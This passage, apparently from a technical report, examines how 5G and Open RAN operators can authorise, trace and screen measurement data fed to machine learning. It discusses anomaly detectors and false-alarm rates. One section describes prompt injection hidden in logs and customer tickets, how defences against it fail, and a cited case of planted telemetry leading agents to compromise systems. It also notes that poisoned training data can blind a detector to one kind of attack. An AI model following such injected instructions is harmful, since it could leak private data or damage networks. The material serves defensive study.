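The permissions come partly from the producer's entry in the register, which lists the types of function that may use the producer's services (3GPP, *7.1.4 Network Function Service Authorization*). If another consumer later asks for data that the DCCF already collects, the producer must approve that consumer too. Otherwise, anyone with access to the DCCF could get data that the producer would refuse to supply directly.

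The procedure is weaker when the NRF was built to Release 16 or earlier of the standards, because such an NRF checks the NWDAF's permission but not the DCCF's, and its tokens don't include the DCCF's identity. The producer then has to use whatever method the operator has set up to determine whether the DCCF can be trusted. Operators rarely replace a whole core at once, so they should check for this case.

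These steps mainly protect the producer's data from unauthorised readers and do less to protect the NWDAF from bad data. 3GPP does require core functions to authenticate each other and protect their messages in transit, and a function needs a token to supply data to an analytics function. The NWDAF can therefore verify which function sent the data, but not whether the data are correct.

According to a draft of 3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for Network Automation* (2021), protection at the network level was sound, but the data that machine learning models used were not subject to security controls. The draft adds that even an authenticated function cannot be trusted if it is misconfigured or its internal data are corrupt. It proposed requiring protection to keep analytics functions from processing tampered data. 3GPP's *Security aspects of eNA* (2021), a draft of the rules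 that followed later that year, covers authorisation and protection in transit but has no clause on checking whether the data are accurate.

Data are also vulnerable when they pass through a messaging framework, a system that distributes them to many consumers. 3GPP doesn't standardise the framework, and the 2021 study warns that it might not be trustworthy and could alter the data. The draft calls for end-to-end protection, so that only the producer and consumer could read or change the data. But it also questions whether this is possible, because the adaptors at each end have to process and reformat the data. The later specification requires protection on the links to the framework's adaptor, so an attacker who controls the framework could still change data between one protected link and the next.

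Some data also come from applications outside the operator's network, such as a video service that reports how well its streams are working. These reports have to enter through a gateway called the network exposure function, which gives the operator one place to authenticate outside sources. The company that runs the application remains responsible for the accuracy of its reports.

### Missing and misconfigured controls

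A control in a specification protects a network only if the vendor builds it and the operator turns it on. Villa and colleagues summarise tests of two open-source projects, µONOS and O-RAN SC. In these tests, the servers handling policies from the slower controller often supported neither TLS nor OAuth, a standard for access tokens. Other researchers showed that an attacker could intercept and change policies when a network didn't enforce TLS. In the steering example, such an attacker could change the 5% threshold for a handover without altering any measurements.

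Villa and colleagues also found 27 published vulnerabilities in Open RAN software. Of the 21 weaknesses behind the vulnerabilities they analysed, 11 were memory errors, many of them in code that reads incoming messages. Such an error might let an attacker without a valid certificate crash the controller or possibly take control of it. As with other studies of open-source code, the findings may not apply to commercial products.

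Breaches at large operators show that their access controls do fail, although these cases involved stolen or exposed data, not falsified measurements. Gajjar and colleagues describe a misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 in the UK that exposed the locations and types of customers' devices. They also cite a breach at Japan's NTT Com that affected nearly 18,000 organisations, and one at South Korea's SK Telecom that leaked 26.96 million records. At an industry conference in 2025, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre blamed basic flaws such as default passwords for a large share of telecom breaches. Fixing these flaws would probably cost less than most defences designed for machine learning.

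The specifications also have gaps. The O-RAN Alliance compared its security requirements with a four-level US government maturity model. Most parts of the architecture met the second level, called "initial". The gaps included automated management of access rights, which matters because the permissions an xApp should have can change whenever its developer updates it.

### Records of where data came from

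Some bad data will get past these checks. To remove the bad data later, the operator needs a record of where each measurement came from. A useful record would show the source and the certificate it used, when the source took the measurement and when the controller received it, and every application that handled it on the way. It would also link to any model trained on the measurement.

Suppose an operator learns on Friday that someone stole a distributed unit's private key on Monday. If the operator has good records, it can find and remove everything that arrived under that certificate since Monday and identify the models that learned from it. Otherwise, it has to either discard the week's data from every cell or keep data that may be false.

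Storing the origin of each record takes a manageable amount of space. If 500 phones each produce one record per second, the network collects 43.2 million records a day. At an assumed 100 bytes of origin data per record, that adds about 4.3 gigabytes a day. The operator could save space by storing the origin once per E2 message, since one message can cover many phones.

Data are harder to trace to their source once software combines them. A distributed unit condenses many radio signals into one throughput figure, so a record that starts at the unit won't show which phone caused an odd value. A messaging adaptor in the core can merge several notifications into one, according to the 2021 study. Unless the adaptor keeps a list of the original sources, the operator can't remove one source's contribution without discarding the rest.

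Existing specifications provide parts of such a record. The O-RAN Alliance requires security logs to include the time of each event and the identity of the equipment that generated it. The DCCF keeps track of data subscriptions, so it could help an operator find every recipient of a bad batch. Under 3GPP's *5.5 Data Collection*, the NWDAF and the core's data repository can also register with the DCCF profiles of the data they collect. But security logs cover events, not individual measurements, and a subscription list doesn't show which measurements a model learned from. An operator would have to link each measurement to its source and to the models trained on it.

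Records of where data come from also need protection. If an xApp can edit both a measurement and the record of its origin, it can change the measurement and attribute the false value to a cell that reported correctly. The Alliance's rules for security logs, which include strict access limits and protection against tampering, would suit origin records too.

Even complete records don't show which source the operator should distrust. A report of a stolen key can identify the source, but there is no such report when a cell sends false data under its own valid certificate. The operator then has to look for signs of manipulation in the measurements themselves.

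## How does anomaly screening tell a false report from a true one?

Anomaly screening scores each incoming record by how far it departs from what the operator expects, and flags those that score above a threshold. The expectation can come from physics, from other measurements taken at the same time, or from a model that has learned what genuine records look like. Because screening can't compare a record with the truth directly, it can detect a false report only if the report disagrees with something the attacker didn't also change.

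### Impossible values and contradictions

The simplest screen rejects impossible values. A cell can't use more than 100% of its radio resources, and a channel quality indicator (CQI), a phone's rating of the signal it receives, must be a whole number from 0 to 15. Some values are possible alone but not in sequence. If a phone's recorded position changes by two kilometres in one second, the phone would have to be travelling at 7,200 km/h.

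These checks need no training data and almost no computing time, and an engineer can see immediately why a record failed.

Contradictions between measurements are harder for an attacker to avoid. Suppose a cell reports a total throughput of 80 Mbps and ten connected phones averaging 5 Mbps each. The phones account for only 50 Mbps, so at least one figure is wrong. An attacker who controls the cell could inflate the phones' figures to match, but has less control over what other cells and phones report. If the cell reports that five phones arrived from neighbouring cells in the last minute, those cells should have reported five departures. Phones' reports to neighbouring cells can also be used to check the cell's report of its own signal.

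Genuine measurements never agree perfectly, because equipment rounds them and takes them at slightly different moments. The operator therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a careful attacker can keep false reports within it.

*Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested consistency checks on a small 5G network with one base station. Two commercial phones and a programmable radio provided normal traffic. The radio then misbehaved by transmitting with more power than the base station had instructed, letting its timing drift, or sending short bursts in spectrum the base station hadn't assigned to it. It remained authenticated throughout, so the identity checks in the previous section would not have stopped it.

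The screening compared records that normally agree. It checked received signal strength against the channel quality indicator (CQI), timing against the values expected from a stationary phone, and received energy against the base station's log of which devices had permission to transmit. The table shows the share of samples in the manipulated runs that failed a check.

| Manipulation | Milder version | Stronger version |
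|---|---|---|
| Extra transmit power | 9–12% (2 dB extra) | 18–24% (4 dB extra) |
| Timing drift | 11–14% (0.4 units per minute) | 35–41% (0.9 units per minute) |
| Unassigned bursts | 17–21% (2.5% of the time) | 48–53% (5% of the time) |

In the normal runs, the share of samples that broke a rule stayed below 1% overall, although the paper also gives values between 0.5 and 1.5% over the course of a run. The base station measured the radio link 20 times a second, so if 1% of samples break a rule by chance, a violation occurs about every five seconds. An operator would therefore have to look at the rate of violations over a longer period instead of reacting to each one.

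The manipulations barely affected the individual measurements that an operator would normally watch. When the phone transmitted with 4 dB of extra power, the base station received a signal about 3.7 dB stronger, while the CQI rose by less than half a step and the error rate stayed low. Ganiuly and colleagues attribute the small change in CQI to rounding and averaging. A simpler explanation is that the CQI describes the link from the base station to the phone, which the phone's transmit power doesn't affect. Received signal strength and CQI normally rise and fall together as a phone moves, and extra power breaks that relationship.

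However, the phones in this experiment didn't move, and the room was shielded from outside interference. On a street, buildings and passing buses would disturb the same relationships and almost certainly raise the normal violation rate. The strongest result, for unassigned bursts, also depended partly on a separate spectrum monitor that most cell sites probably don't have.

The experiment also assumed an honest base station. A dishonest one can write signal, timing and scheduling records that agree perfectly. Yu, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Visibility Gap*, make a similar point about radio units, which can falsify measurements even after proving their identity. They propose a small reporting program in the radio unit's controller, tied to a security chip, that signs a summary of the unit's current settings. Each reporting cycle takes about 200 milliseconds to process.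 An operator could then compare a unit's claims with settings that the unit's owner can't easily forge. The signed summary covers only the settings, so it would reveal a changed transmit gain but not an exaggerated throughput measurement.

### Reconstruction error

An engineer can write down a few relationships between measurements, but a network reports hundreds of measurements, and many depend on the time of day or the cell's location. A learned screen instead finds the relationships in past data.

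Many learned screens use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. Training adjusts the network until it can rebuild genuine records closely. The compressed version has too little room to store every value separately, so the network has to rely on patterns, such as throughput rising with the number of phones. When a record breaks those patterns, the rebuilt version differs more from the original. The size of that difference is the reconstruction error, which researchers often calculate as a mean squared error:

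error = [(x₁ − r₁)² + (x₂ − r₂)² + … + (xₙ − rₙ)²] / n

Here the x's are the n values in the record and the r's are the rebuilt values.

As an invented example, take a cell's use of radio resources, its throughput and its number of phones, each as a fraction of the maximum. The cell reports (0.62, 0.55, 0.58), and the autoencoder rebuilds this as (0.60, 0.57, 0.57). The differences are 0.02, −0.02 and 0.01:

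(0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) / 3 = 0.0003

Now suppose the cell falsifies its throughput to 0.90. The autoencoder has never seen such high throughput with so few phones, and it rebuilds the record as (0.61, 0.58, 0.57):

(0.0001 + 0.1024 + 0.0001) / 3 = 0.0342

The error is 114 times as large, so a threshold of 0.001 would easily separate the two records. Nearly all of the error comes from the second value, so an engineer can see where to look.

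A smaller exaggeration is much harder to detect. If the cell reports a throughput of 0.60 and the autoencoder rebuilds the record as (0.61, 0.57, 0.57), the error is about 0.0004, well below the threshold. Yet the reported throughput is 9% too high, which is more than the 5% margin in the O-RAN SC steering example.

Reconstruction error measures how unfamiliar a record is. It can be large for a true report from a cell next to a football stadium on match day, and small for a false report that resembles ordinary traffic.

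### MARRS: comparing a cell with the rest of the network

MARRS, the detector that *Rogue Cell* proposes against cells that send false reports, is meant to reduce this problem by comparing each cell's report with the rest of the network. If a cell's throughput rises while its neighbours also become busier, the cause may be a crowd. If one cell's figures improve and nothing else in the network changes to match, the report is more suspicious.

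The detector works in four stages:

1. It collects 11 measurements for each cell and divides them into overlapping time windows. Five describe the cell: its throughput, its use of radio resources, and how many phones it is serving, has gained and has lost. The other six are the average and the spread of its phones' download throughput, signal strength and signal quality.
2. Each cell has its own autoencoder, which compresses a window into a short list of numbers. The autoencoder is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward from earlier steps.
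3. The detector averages the compressed lists of all the other cells and attaches the result to the cell's own list.
4. A second autoencoder for each cell takes this combined list and tries to rebuild the original 11 measurements. If the reconstruction error reaches a threshold, the detector labels the cell's report untrusted.

With e(c) as the compressed list for cell c, and n cells in the network, the input to the second autoencoder is:

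input(c) = e(c) joined to [sum of e(j) for every other cell j] / (n − 1)

The second autoencoder therefore rebuilds a cell's report partly from what the rest of the network was doing at the time. Averaging the other cells' lists keeps the input small however many cells there are, but it gives a distant cell as much weight as a neighboring one. It also lets false reports affect the comparison. If two of six cells send false reports, the average used to check either one includes the other's false list among its five.

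The researchers trained MARRS on 10,531 records from the simulated network described earlier. All the training records were genuine, so the autoencoders never saw an attack. The threshold did depend on attacks, because the researchers chose the value that gave the best F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged records that really were manipulated) with the detection rate (the share of manipulated records that the screen flags, which many papers call recall):

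F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Calculating the threshold requires reports already labelled as false. If the researchers chose the threshold on the final test data, the screening will look somewhat more accurate than it is.

The table compares MARRS with two simpler methods, an isolation forest and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The isolation forest is the same type of model that O-RAN SC uses to find phones with poor service. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the genuine training data and flags anything outside it.

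| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 83.7% | 52.2% | 100% | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM | 87.1% | 57.8% | 98.5% | 0.730 |
| MARRS | 99.2% | 95.8% | 100% | 0.978 |

All three screens found nearly every attack, but they differed widely in how often they flagged honest cells. The paper doesn't give false positive rates (the share of genuine windows flagged), but its other figures imply them. About 18% of the test windows must have been malicious. The isolation forest flagged about 20% of the genuine windows, the one-class SVM about 15%, and MARRS about 1%. The paper also doesn't state the size of the test set, so that 1% could be a few windows or several hundred.

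The evidence that MARRS needs its second stage is weaker. With only the first autoencoders, the researchers report an accuracy of 91.7%, a precision of 93.2% and a detection rate of 100%. Those figures can't all be right. With a detection rate of 100%, the only errors were false alarms, which made up 6.8% of the flagged windows and therefore at most 6.8% of all windows. Accuracy must then have been at least 93.2%.

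Another version gave each cell's autoencoder the uncompressed average measurements of the other cells. It had an F1 of 0.965, but its figures imply that about half the windows in the test set were malicious. The figures for a plain autoencoder, the paper's third benchmark, imply the same. The plain autoencoder's accuracy, precision, detection rate and F1 are also identical to those of MARRS trained on the smallest portion of the data, which suggests a copying error. A network-wide view may well help, but these comparisons don't show how much.

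The researchers also tested a version that flags a sequence of windows only if most or all of them exceed the threshold. This eliminated false positives at every sequence length they tested, but it missed some attacks. The operator also has to wait for enough windows to arrive, and a cell that sends false reports only occasionally might never exceed the threshold often enough to be flagged.

### A screen trained on false measurements

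Alimohammadi and colleagues instead included examples of falsified data in their model's training. Their screen checks individual phones rather than cells, and they assume that someone has either altered reports on the E2 link or taken over a base station unit.

The testbed connected FlexRIC, the open-source controller from their earlier test of E2 messages, to a commercial emulator that imitated 50 phones and three base stations, each with three distributed units, one per cell. Half the phones used a service for fast data, and half used one for very reliable connections with little delay. Every second, the screen received six measurements for each phone: throughput, radio resource blocks in use and packets per second, each for both upload and download. An LSTM network examined ten consecutive records at a time, or about ten seconds of a phone's activity.

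To create false data, the researchers chose phones and periods at random and multiplied the average and variation of those phones' measurements by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. They used 80% of the resulting dataset for training. In the live test, they altered the reports as they arrived from the emulator.

| Amplification factor | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 98.29% | 0.01% |
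| 1.3 | 97.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 99.40% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 99.00% | 0.01% |

The detection rate doesn't rise steadily with the amplification, although one would expect larger lies to be easier to find. The screen was probably already close to its limit at 1.2, and the experiment didn't include changes of 5 or 10%, so it doesn't show how small an exaggeration must be to escape detection.

They also tried three other types of neural network on the same task.

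| Type | How it reads the ten records | Trainable parameters | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | One at a time, with a memory of earlier records | 131,076 | 0.15 ms |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | One at a time, with a simpler memory | 89,732 | 0.13 ms |
| Transformer | All together, weighing each record against the others | 71,812 | 0.14 ms |
| One-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) | With short filters that slide along the sequence | 34,436 | 0.05 ms |

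All four networks detected more than 97.9% of the false records, with false positive rates typically at or below 0.07%. The convolutional network was three times as fast as the LSTM but flagged more genuine records. The researchers chose the LSTM because it had the fewest false positives. For most operators the choice probably matters little, since the differences are small and even the slowest network needs only a fraction of a millisecond. The false records in the test were probably easy to recognise, since four such different designs did almost equally well.

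The setup could have made the task easier still, because the screen received each phone's identifier and the time of each record along with the six measurements. If the same phones were targets in both the training data and the live test, the screen could have learned to flag those particular phones. An operator repeating the experiment should test the screen on phones that were absent from the training data.

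### Limits of the learned screens

The tests of MARRS and the LSTM screen used known kinds of attack. The LSTM screen was trained to find amplified measurements and then tested on the same task. Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that it targets one type of falsification and could miss slow, stealthy changes. MARRS learned only from genuine data, so it should depend less on the type of attack, but its developers tested it only against their own attacks.

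A slow attack can evade these screens because they compare each report only with recent ones. Suppose an attacker raises a cell's reported throughput by 0.1% every ten seconds. Each change is far smaller than normal variation, but after about half an hour the figure is 20% too high. An operator could look for this by comparing each cell with its own average for the same hour in previous weeks. That would take longer to set up and would also flag accurate reports whenever traffic grew for ordinary reasons.

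The tests also left out much of what makes real measurements vary. The emulator used for the LSTM screen didn't model radio effects such as fading, in which the signal rises and falls as a phone moves among buildings. In a real network, a phone can lose much of its throughput within a second when its owner steps into a lift. A screen trained without such drops could mistake them for tampering. Alimohammadi and colleagues treat this variation as a question of robustness, which they have studied separately, rather than security. But an operator's screen has to handle natural variation and tampering in the same stream of data. The false positive rate of 0.01 to 0.02% is therefore likely too low for a live network.

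The closest evidence to live use comes from *KPI-Aware Multimodal Anomaly Detection for 5G and Open RAN Telemetry* (2026), which describes a screen that combines numerical measurements with short text summaries of the kind an operator's staff might write. The researchers tested it partly on packet traces from real 5G networks, into which they inserted anomalies designed to look realistic. According to the paper, the screen now runs in pre-production shadow mode at the equipment maker Nokia, where it scores data continuously without controlling anything. The paper reports strong detection of anomalies in general, but doesn't show how well the screen would find deliberate manipulation.

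The protection a learned screen provides also depends on its place in the data path. The LSTM screen writes accepted measurements to a shared database, so that database still needs the limits on write access described in the previous section. The design also lets xApps with very tight deadlines read the raw reports, so the screen does not protect them.

Yu and colleagues object more generally that learned detectors rely on the integrity of the data they are supposed to check. This is fair when one attacker controls most of the data about a cell, as the cell's own operator might. It is less convincing when a screen can compare sources that belong to different companies, because an attacker would have to control several of them. The objection also applies to training. According to ETSI, poisoned training data can produce a detector that works normally but always ignores one pattern of malicious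 activity. Attackers who know how a detector works can also change data in ways designed to get past it, which a later section covers.

### Look-alike characters in signalling messages

Some screens check text instead of numbers. A phone and the network exchange signalling messages to set up a connection, and an xApp can search these messages for signs of an attack. The screens in *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, from August 2025, look for connection requests in which an attacker reuses another phone's temporary identifier to disrupt that phone's service.

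The data came from a testbed with four smartphone models and from a network emulator, and contained only three of these attacks. The researchers added 17 more, for a total of 20 among 1,016 messages. They first tested ten autoencoders, each examining a different number of consecutive messages. Most had an F1 above 0.75 on unaltered text. The autoencoders crashed on the look-alike characters, as described in the previous section, because the program that converted messages into numbers had no code for those characters.

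The researchers then tried Meta's Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, without training it for the task. A program gave the model the latest messages and a description of what to look for, and the model classified the messages as normal or anomalous. It processed all 1,016 messages, including the five altered ones, without crashing. Each message took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, which is fast enough for a one-second control loop but not for a ten-millisecond one.

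But the model was a poor detector, with an F1 between 0.087 and 0.319 depending on how many messages it processed at once. Flagging every message would have scored about 0.04. The scores cover the whole dataset, so they don't show whether the model correctly classified the two altered messages that were part of an attack. The experiment shows only that a language model can keep running on altered text. Llama 3.1 is a small model from 2024, and a newer one might do better.

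*From Description to Detection* (2025), another paper on using language models to detect the same attack, acknowledges that unusual characters could also cause a language model to give the wrong answer. It suggests training the model on manipulated messages and restricting access to the shared data layer.

A conventional fix would probably work better. The names of signalling messages come from a published standard, so a program can check each name against the complete list before the message reaches the detector. A name that isn't on the list means either a fault or an attack, and the program should raise an alert. The researchers point out that error handling could prevent the crash but might cause the detector to skip the altered message, which is what the attacker wanted. The program should therefore treat any message it can't read as suspicious.

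### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

A list of permitted names doesn't help with free-form text such as error logs and customers' trouble tickets, which operators increasingly want language models to read. Mayhoub and colleagues expect a new generation of control applications to use logs, written policies and records of past decisions as well as numerical measurements.

Language models can be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model should treat only as data. According to ETSI, logs and traces may contain instructions or code that downstream systems execute. ETSI considers models that sort customers' tickets to be at high risk, because the customer writes the text. A successful attack could make the model reveal private information or give a customer false information. In some jurisdictions, the model's answers might legally bind the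 operator.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper about investigating break-ins to cloud systems, explains how an outsider can write to a network's logs. Logs record what users send, including the names they give to files and their software's description of itself, and a good log copies this text exactly. In a mobile network, a phone specifies which data network to use, so a log of the request might contain text chosen by whoever controls the phone. The record would come from a genuine network function, and all its numbers could be normal.

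*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of language models that help security staff, describes four ways to give log text to a model. The least careful is to paste the log straight into the prompt. A better method puts each field between labels and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. A program can also remove phrases that look like instructions before the text reaches the model. The most restrictive method limits the model's answer to a fixed set of choices, such as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious".

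Each method can fail. Labels work only if the model follows them. A filter that searches for known phrases can miss a new wording, or a familiar one spelled with look-alike letters. Limiting the model to fixed choices stops it from leaking information in its answer, but a hidden instruction could still make it choose "benign" for an attack. The paper treats these methods as baselines, not as complete protection. ETSI is more optimistic about tickets, saying that cleaning the prompts and basing answers on approved documents, such as frequently asked questions, can largely reduce the risks.

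There is some evidence that screening works better when it uses the structure of the data. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on language models that manage computer systems. Attackers sent requests that planted misleading telemetry, and the models responded by compromising those systems. A filter that used the telemetry's structure blocked the attacks without harming normal performance. This was not a telecom network, but the approach should suit network logs, where most fields have a known format. If a field should contain an error code, a program can reject a sentence there without understanding it.

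A customer's description of a fault has no fixed format, and a real complaint may well contain something that reads like an instruction, such as "please restart my connection". An operator can't reject every ticket like that, but it can limit the damage by having the model choose a support team from a list and giving it no access to customer records or network controls. A malicious ticket could then reach the wrong team, but the staff there could forward it to the right one.

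## How many false alarms can a network afford?

Any screen that scores records needs a threshold for flagging them. Because the scores of false and genuine records overlap, lowering the threshold catches more manipulation, including smaller exaggerations, but also flags more genuine records. A network produces so many genuine records that even if a screen is very accurate, most of its alarms can be false.

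### The trade-off as a curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between detection and false alarms. It plots a screen's detection rate on the vertical axis against its false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The curve runs from (0, 0), where no record exceeds the threshold, to (1, 1), where every record does and the screen flags them all, manipulated or genuine. Flagging records at random gives points on the straight line between these corners. A good screen's curve rises almost vertically from (0, 0), so it reaches a high detection rate while flagging few genuine records.

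Only the part of this curve with very low false positive rates matters for a mobile network. Alimohammadi and colleagues reported rates mostly between 0.01% and 0.07%, which would lie within a tenth of a millimetre of the left edge on a plot ten centimetres wide. But a screen at 0.07% raises seven times as many false alarms as one at 0.01%.

### Why most alarms can be false

The 500 phones in the earlier example each report once a second, producing 43.2 million records a day. The screen would flag about 4,320 genuine records a day at a false positive rate of 0.01%, and about 30,240 at 0.07%. The LSTM screen's detection test covered only 50 phones, so these figures assume the rates would stay the same in a larger network.

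Whether an operator can trust a flag depends on the screen's precision:

precision = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of all records that attackers have manipulated, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all records that are both manipulated and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are genuine but flagged by mistake.

If attackers manipulate one record in 100,000, there are 432 false records a day. With a detection rate of 98.29%, the figure for the mildest falsification in the LSTM test, the screen flags about 425 of them:

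425 / (425 + 4,320) = 0.09

Precision is about 9%, so roughly ten of every eleven flags are wrong. The screen makes very few mistakes per record, but it examines 100,000 genuine records for every falsified one, so its false alarms still outnumber its correct flags.

People tend to overlook this when they hear that a test is 99% accurate. The error is called the base-rate fallacy, and p is the base rate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the idea to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. His example is a small office network that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. A detector that caught every break-in would still need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. Lowering its detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only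 to 58%.

In the phone example, too, a perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 8.9% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. Someone choosing between two good screens should therefore usually look at the false positive rate first. The published figures are rather coarse for this purpose. If 0.01% is rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, or between 2,160 and 6,480 false flags a day.

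In the next table, the detection rate stays at 98.29% and the other two quantities vary. The rate in the 1% row is close to the rate at which normal samples broke Ganiuly and colleagues' consistency rules.

| False positive rate | False flags a day | Precision if 1 record in 1,000 is false | Precision if 1 in 100,000 is false | Precision if 1 in 1 million is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4,320 | 91% | 9% | 1% |
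| 0.07% | 30,240 | 58% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 1% | 432,000 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Nobody knows the real value of p for a mobile network, and it depends heavily on the attack. The 432 false records in the example are what one phone would send in about seven minutes. If the same phone sent false records all day, one record in 500 would be false and precision would be about 95%. Alarms from the same screen can therefore be trustworthy when an attack is persistent but nearly useless as evidence of a brief one.

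Test results can understate the share of alarms that would be false in a real network, because researchers usually include plenty of attacks in their test data. In *Rogue Cell*, MARRS reached a precision of 95.8% partly because about 18% of the windows in the test set were malicious. In a network of 1,000 cells where one cell continuously reports false data, only one window in 1,000 would be malicious. With the same detection rate and false positive rate, MARRS would have a precision of about 9%.

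### What each mistake costs

Whether a precision of 9% is high enough to act on depends on the action. According to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper about security operations centres (the teams that handle an organisation's security alerts), missed attacks and unnecessary investigations do different amounts of harm, so sorting alerts means weighing one against the other.

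The rule for such decisions is short. Let q be the probability that a particular record is manipulated, Cf the cost of a false alarm and Cm the cost of a miss. If the network acts on the record, it does so wrongly with probability 1 − q, and the expected cost is (1 − q)Cf. If it does nothing, the expected cost is qCm. Acting is cheaper when:

qCm > (1 − q)Cf

Rearranging gives the threshold:

q > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

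Dropping a genuine record does little harm, because the phone sends another a second later. As an invented example, if that harm is 1 and the harm of letting a false record influence a handover is 20, the network should drop a record when its chance of being false exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. A record with a 9% chance of being false should therefore be dropped. With the false positive rate of 0.07%, the chance would be only 1.4%, and the network should keep the record.

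Blocking an honest cell, by contrast, deprives the controller of its measurements of every phone there, so it may steer those phones badly or not at all. If this does as much harm as leaving a dishonest cell connected, Cf equals Cm, and the operator should be more than 50% sure that a cell is dishonest before blocking it. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%.

The evidence required also differs, because a flag on one phone's record is only weak evidence that the whole cell is dishonest. The LSTM test had 50 phones and nine cells. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, those phones would produce 432 false flags a day, or 48 per cell. An operator that blocked each cell at its first flag would wrongly block it after about half an hour on average. Alimohammadi and colleagues' example policy avoids this by blocking a source only when the deviation is large, but they tested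 only dropping records. A sudden crowd can also cause a large deviation, so a large deviation doesn't necessarily mean that manipulation is likely.

The rule requires the probability that each record is false, but 9% is an average over all flags. A record that barely exceeds the threshold is less likely to be false than one that exceeds it many times over. Screens produce scores, and turning a score into a probability requires examples of real attacks, which operators mostly lack. The rule also assumes that acting prevents all of the harm. If dropping a false record prevents only half of it, because the model then works with an outdated value, the operator should halve Cm.

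The rule is useful for finding the break-even point even with rough numbers. At 9% precision, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about ten times as much harm as a false alarm. An engineer who can't quantify either harm can often still judge whether the ratio is above or below ten.

### Waiting for a second flag

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers computer systems where attackers are a tiny share of users. Acting on every signal in such systems is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies to address this dilemma.

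The simplest way to use time is to act only after two flags in a row. If errors were independent, two consecutive false flags would have a probability of 0.01% of 0.01%, or one in 100 million. Instead of 4,320 false flags a day, there would be about 0.4 false pairs a day.

Errors in a real stream aren't independent. Each window the LSTM screen checks shares nine of its ten records with the next, so a genuine but strange record that sets off a flag is still there at the next check. If half of all false flags were followed by another, the network would have about 2,160 false pairs a day, a much smaller improvement than if errors were independent.

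An operator can instead wait ten seconds, until the two windows have no records in common. Both windows may still be unusual for the same reason, since a phone in a lift may have strange throughput for half a minute and a crowd can last for hours. Waiting also gives an attacker more time. A steering xApp can move a phone within a second, so a warning after ten seconds comes too late to prevent the first bad handover, although it could still prevent many later ones.

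Requiring consecutive flags also helps an attacker who sends false data only occasionally. Counting flags over a longer period is more robust. For example, the network could act when a phone gets at least three flags in a minute, whether or not they are consecutive. If errors were independent, 500 phones would produce a false alarm only about once every 40 days. The true rate would be higher because errors are not independent in practice, and the operator would have to measure it on genuine traffic.

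For steering, a reasonable compromise is to drop a suspicious record immediately but act against its source only after repeated flags. Acting against the source does more harm if the alarm is false, so this approach requires more evidence for it.

### When genuine data look false

The calculations so far treat the false positive rate as fixed. In a live network it changes, sometimes within minutes, because of drift: genuine traffic stops resembling the data the screen learned from. *Lightweight PID-Based Drift Mitigation for Cellular Traffic Forecasting* (2026) attributes drift to crowds at special events, changes in how people move, new demand for services and changes to infrastructure. It adds that drift can affect particular cells or travel routes while the network as a whole looks stable.

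A crowd can quickly cause many false alarms, even if the false positive rate is normally low. Suppose a concert brings 100 phones to a small district for three hours, and their unusual traffic raises their false positive rate to 1%. They send 1.08 million records, and the screen wrongly flags 10,800 of them. That is two and a half times the false flags that all 500 phones would normally cause in a day.

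An outage produces a similar pattern in neighbouring cells. When one cell fails, its phones connect to the neighbours, whose load and throughput change abruptly although they are working properly. A software upgrade can change how a base station averages or rounds a measurement, so its reports shift overnight with no change in the traffic. Seasonal change is slower. A cell in a seaside town may be almost empty in February and full in August, and a screen trained on winter data would flag every summer afternoon.

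Engineers can often tell these causes apart from manipulation using information the screen lacks. They know which cells were upgraded and when, and they can check equipment alarms for outages and the local newspaper for concerts. Feeding this information to the screen would probably prevent more false alarms than a better neural network would.

Laboratory tests rarely measure whether false alarms increase when ordinary traffic changes. Axelsson noticed that intrusion detectors evaluated by the US defence research agency DARPA caught far fewer attacks when the attacks were unfamiliar, but didn't raise more false alarms. He suspected this was because the organisers had changed the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. The test of the LSTM screen has the same weakness, since the ordinary traffic in training and testing came from the same emulator. Alimohammadi and colleagues warn that the screen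 may raise false alarms if its training data don't cover the full range of legitimate conditions.

*Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks*, published in 2016, shows how fast a model can go out of date. The researchers used a separate model for each base station to predict dropped calls. When they trained the models on one hour of data and used them in the next, accuracy fell by 12%. The network had more than 13,000 base stations, so keeping every model up to date was a large task. These models were built to predict faults, not to detect manipulation, but a screen that learns what is normal for each cell faces the same difficulty.

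### Resetting the threshold

The operator can reset the model's threshold using recent data, which takes less work than retraining the whole model. To get a false positive rate of 0.01%, the operator sets the threshold at the score that only one in 10,000 genuine records exceeds.

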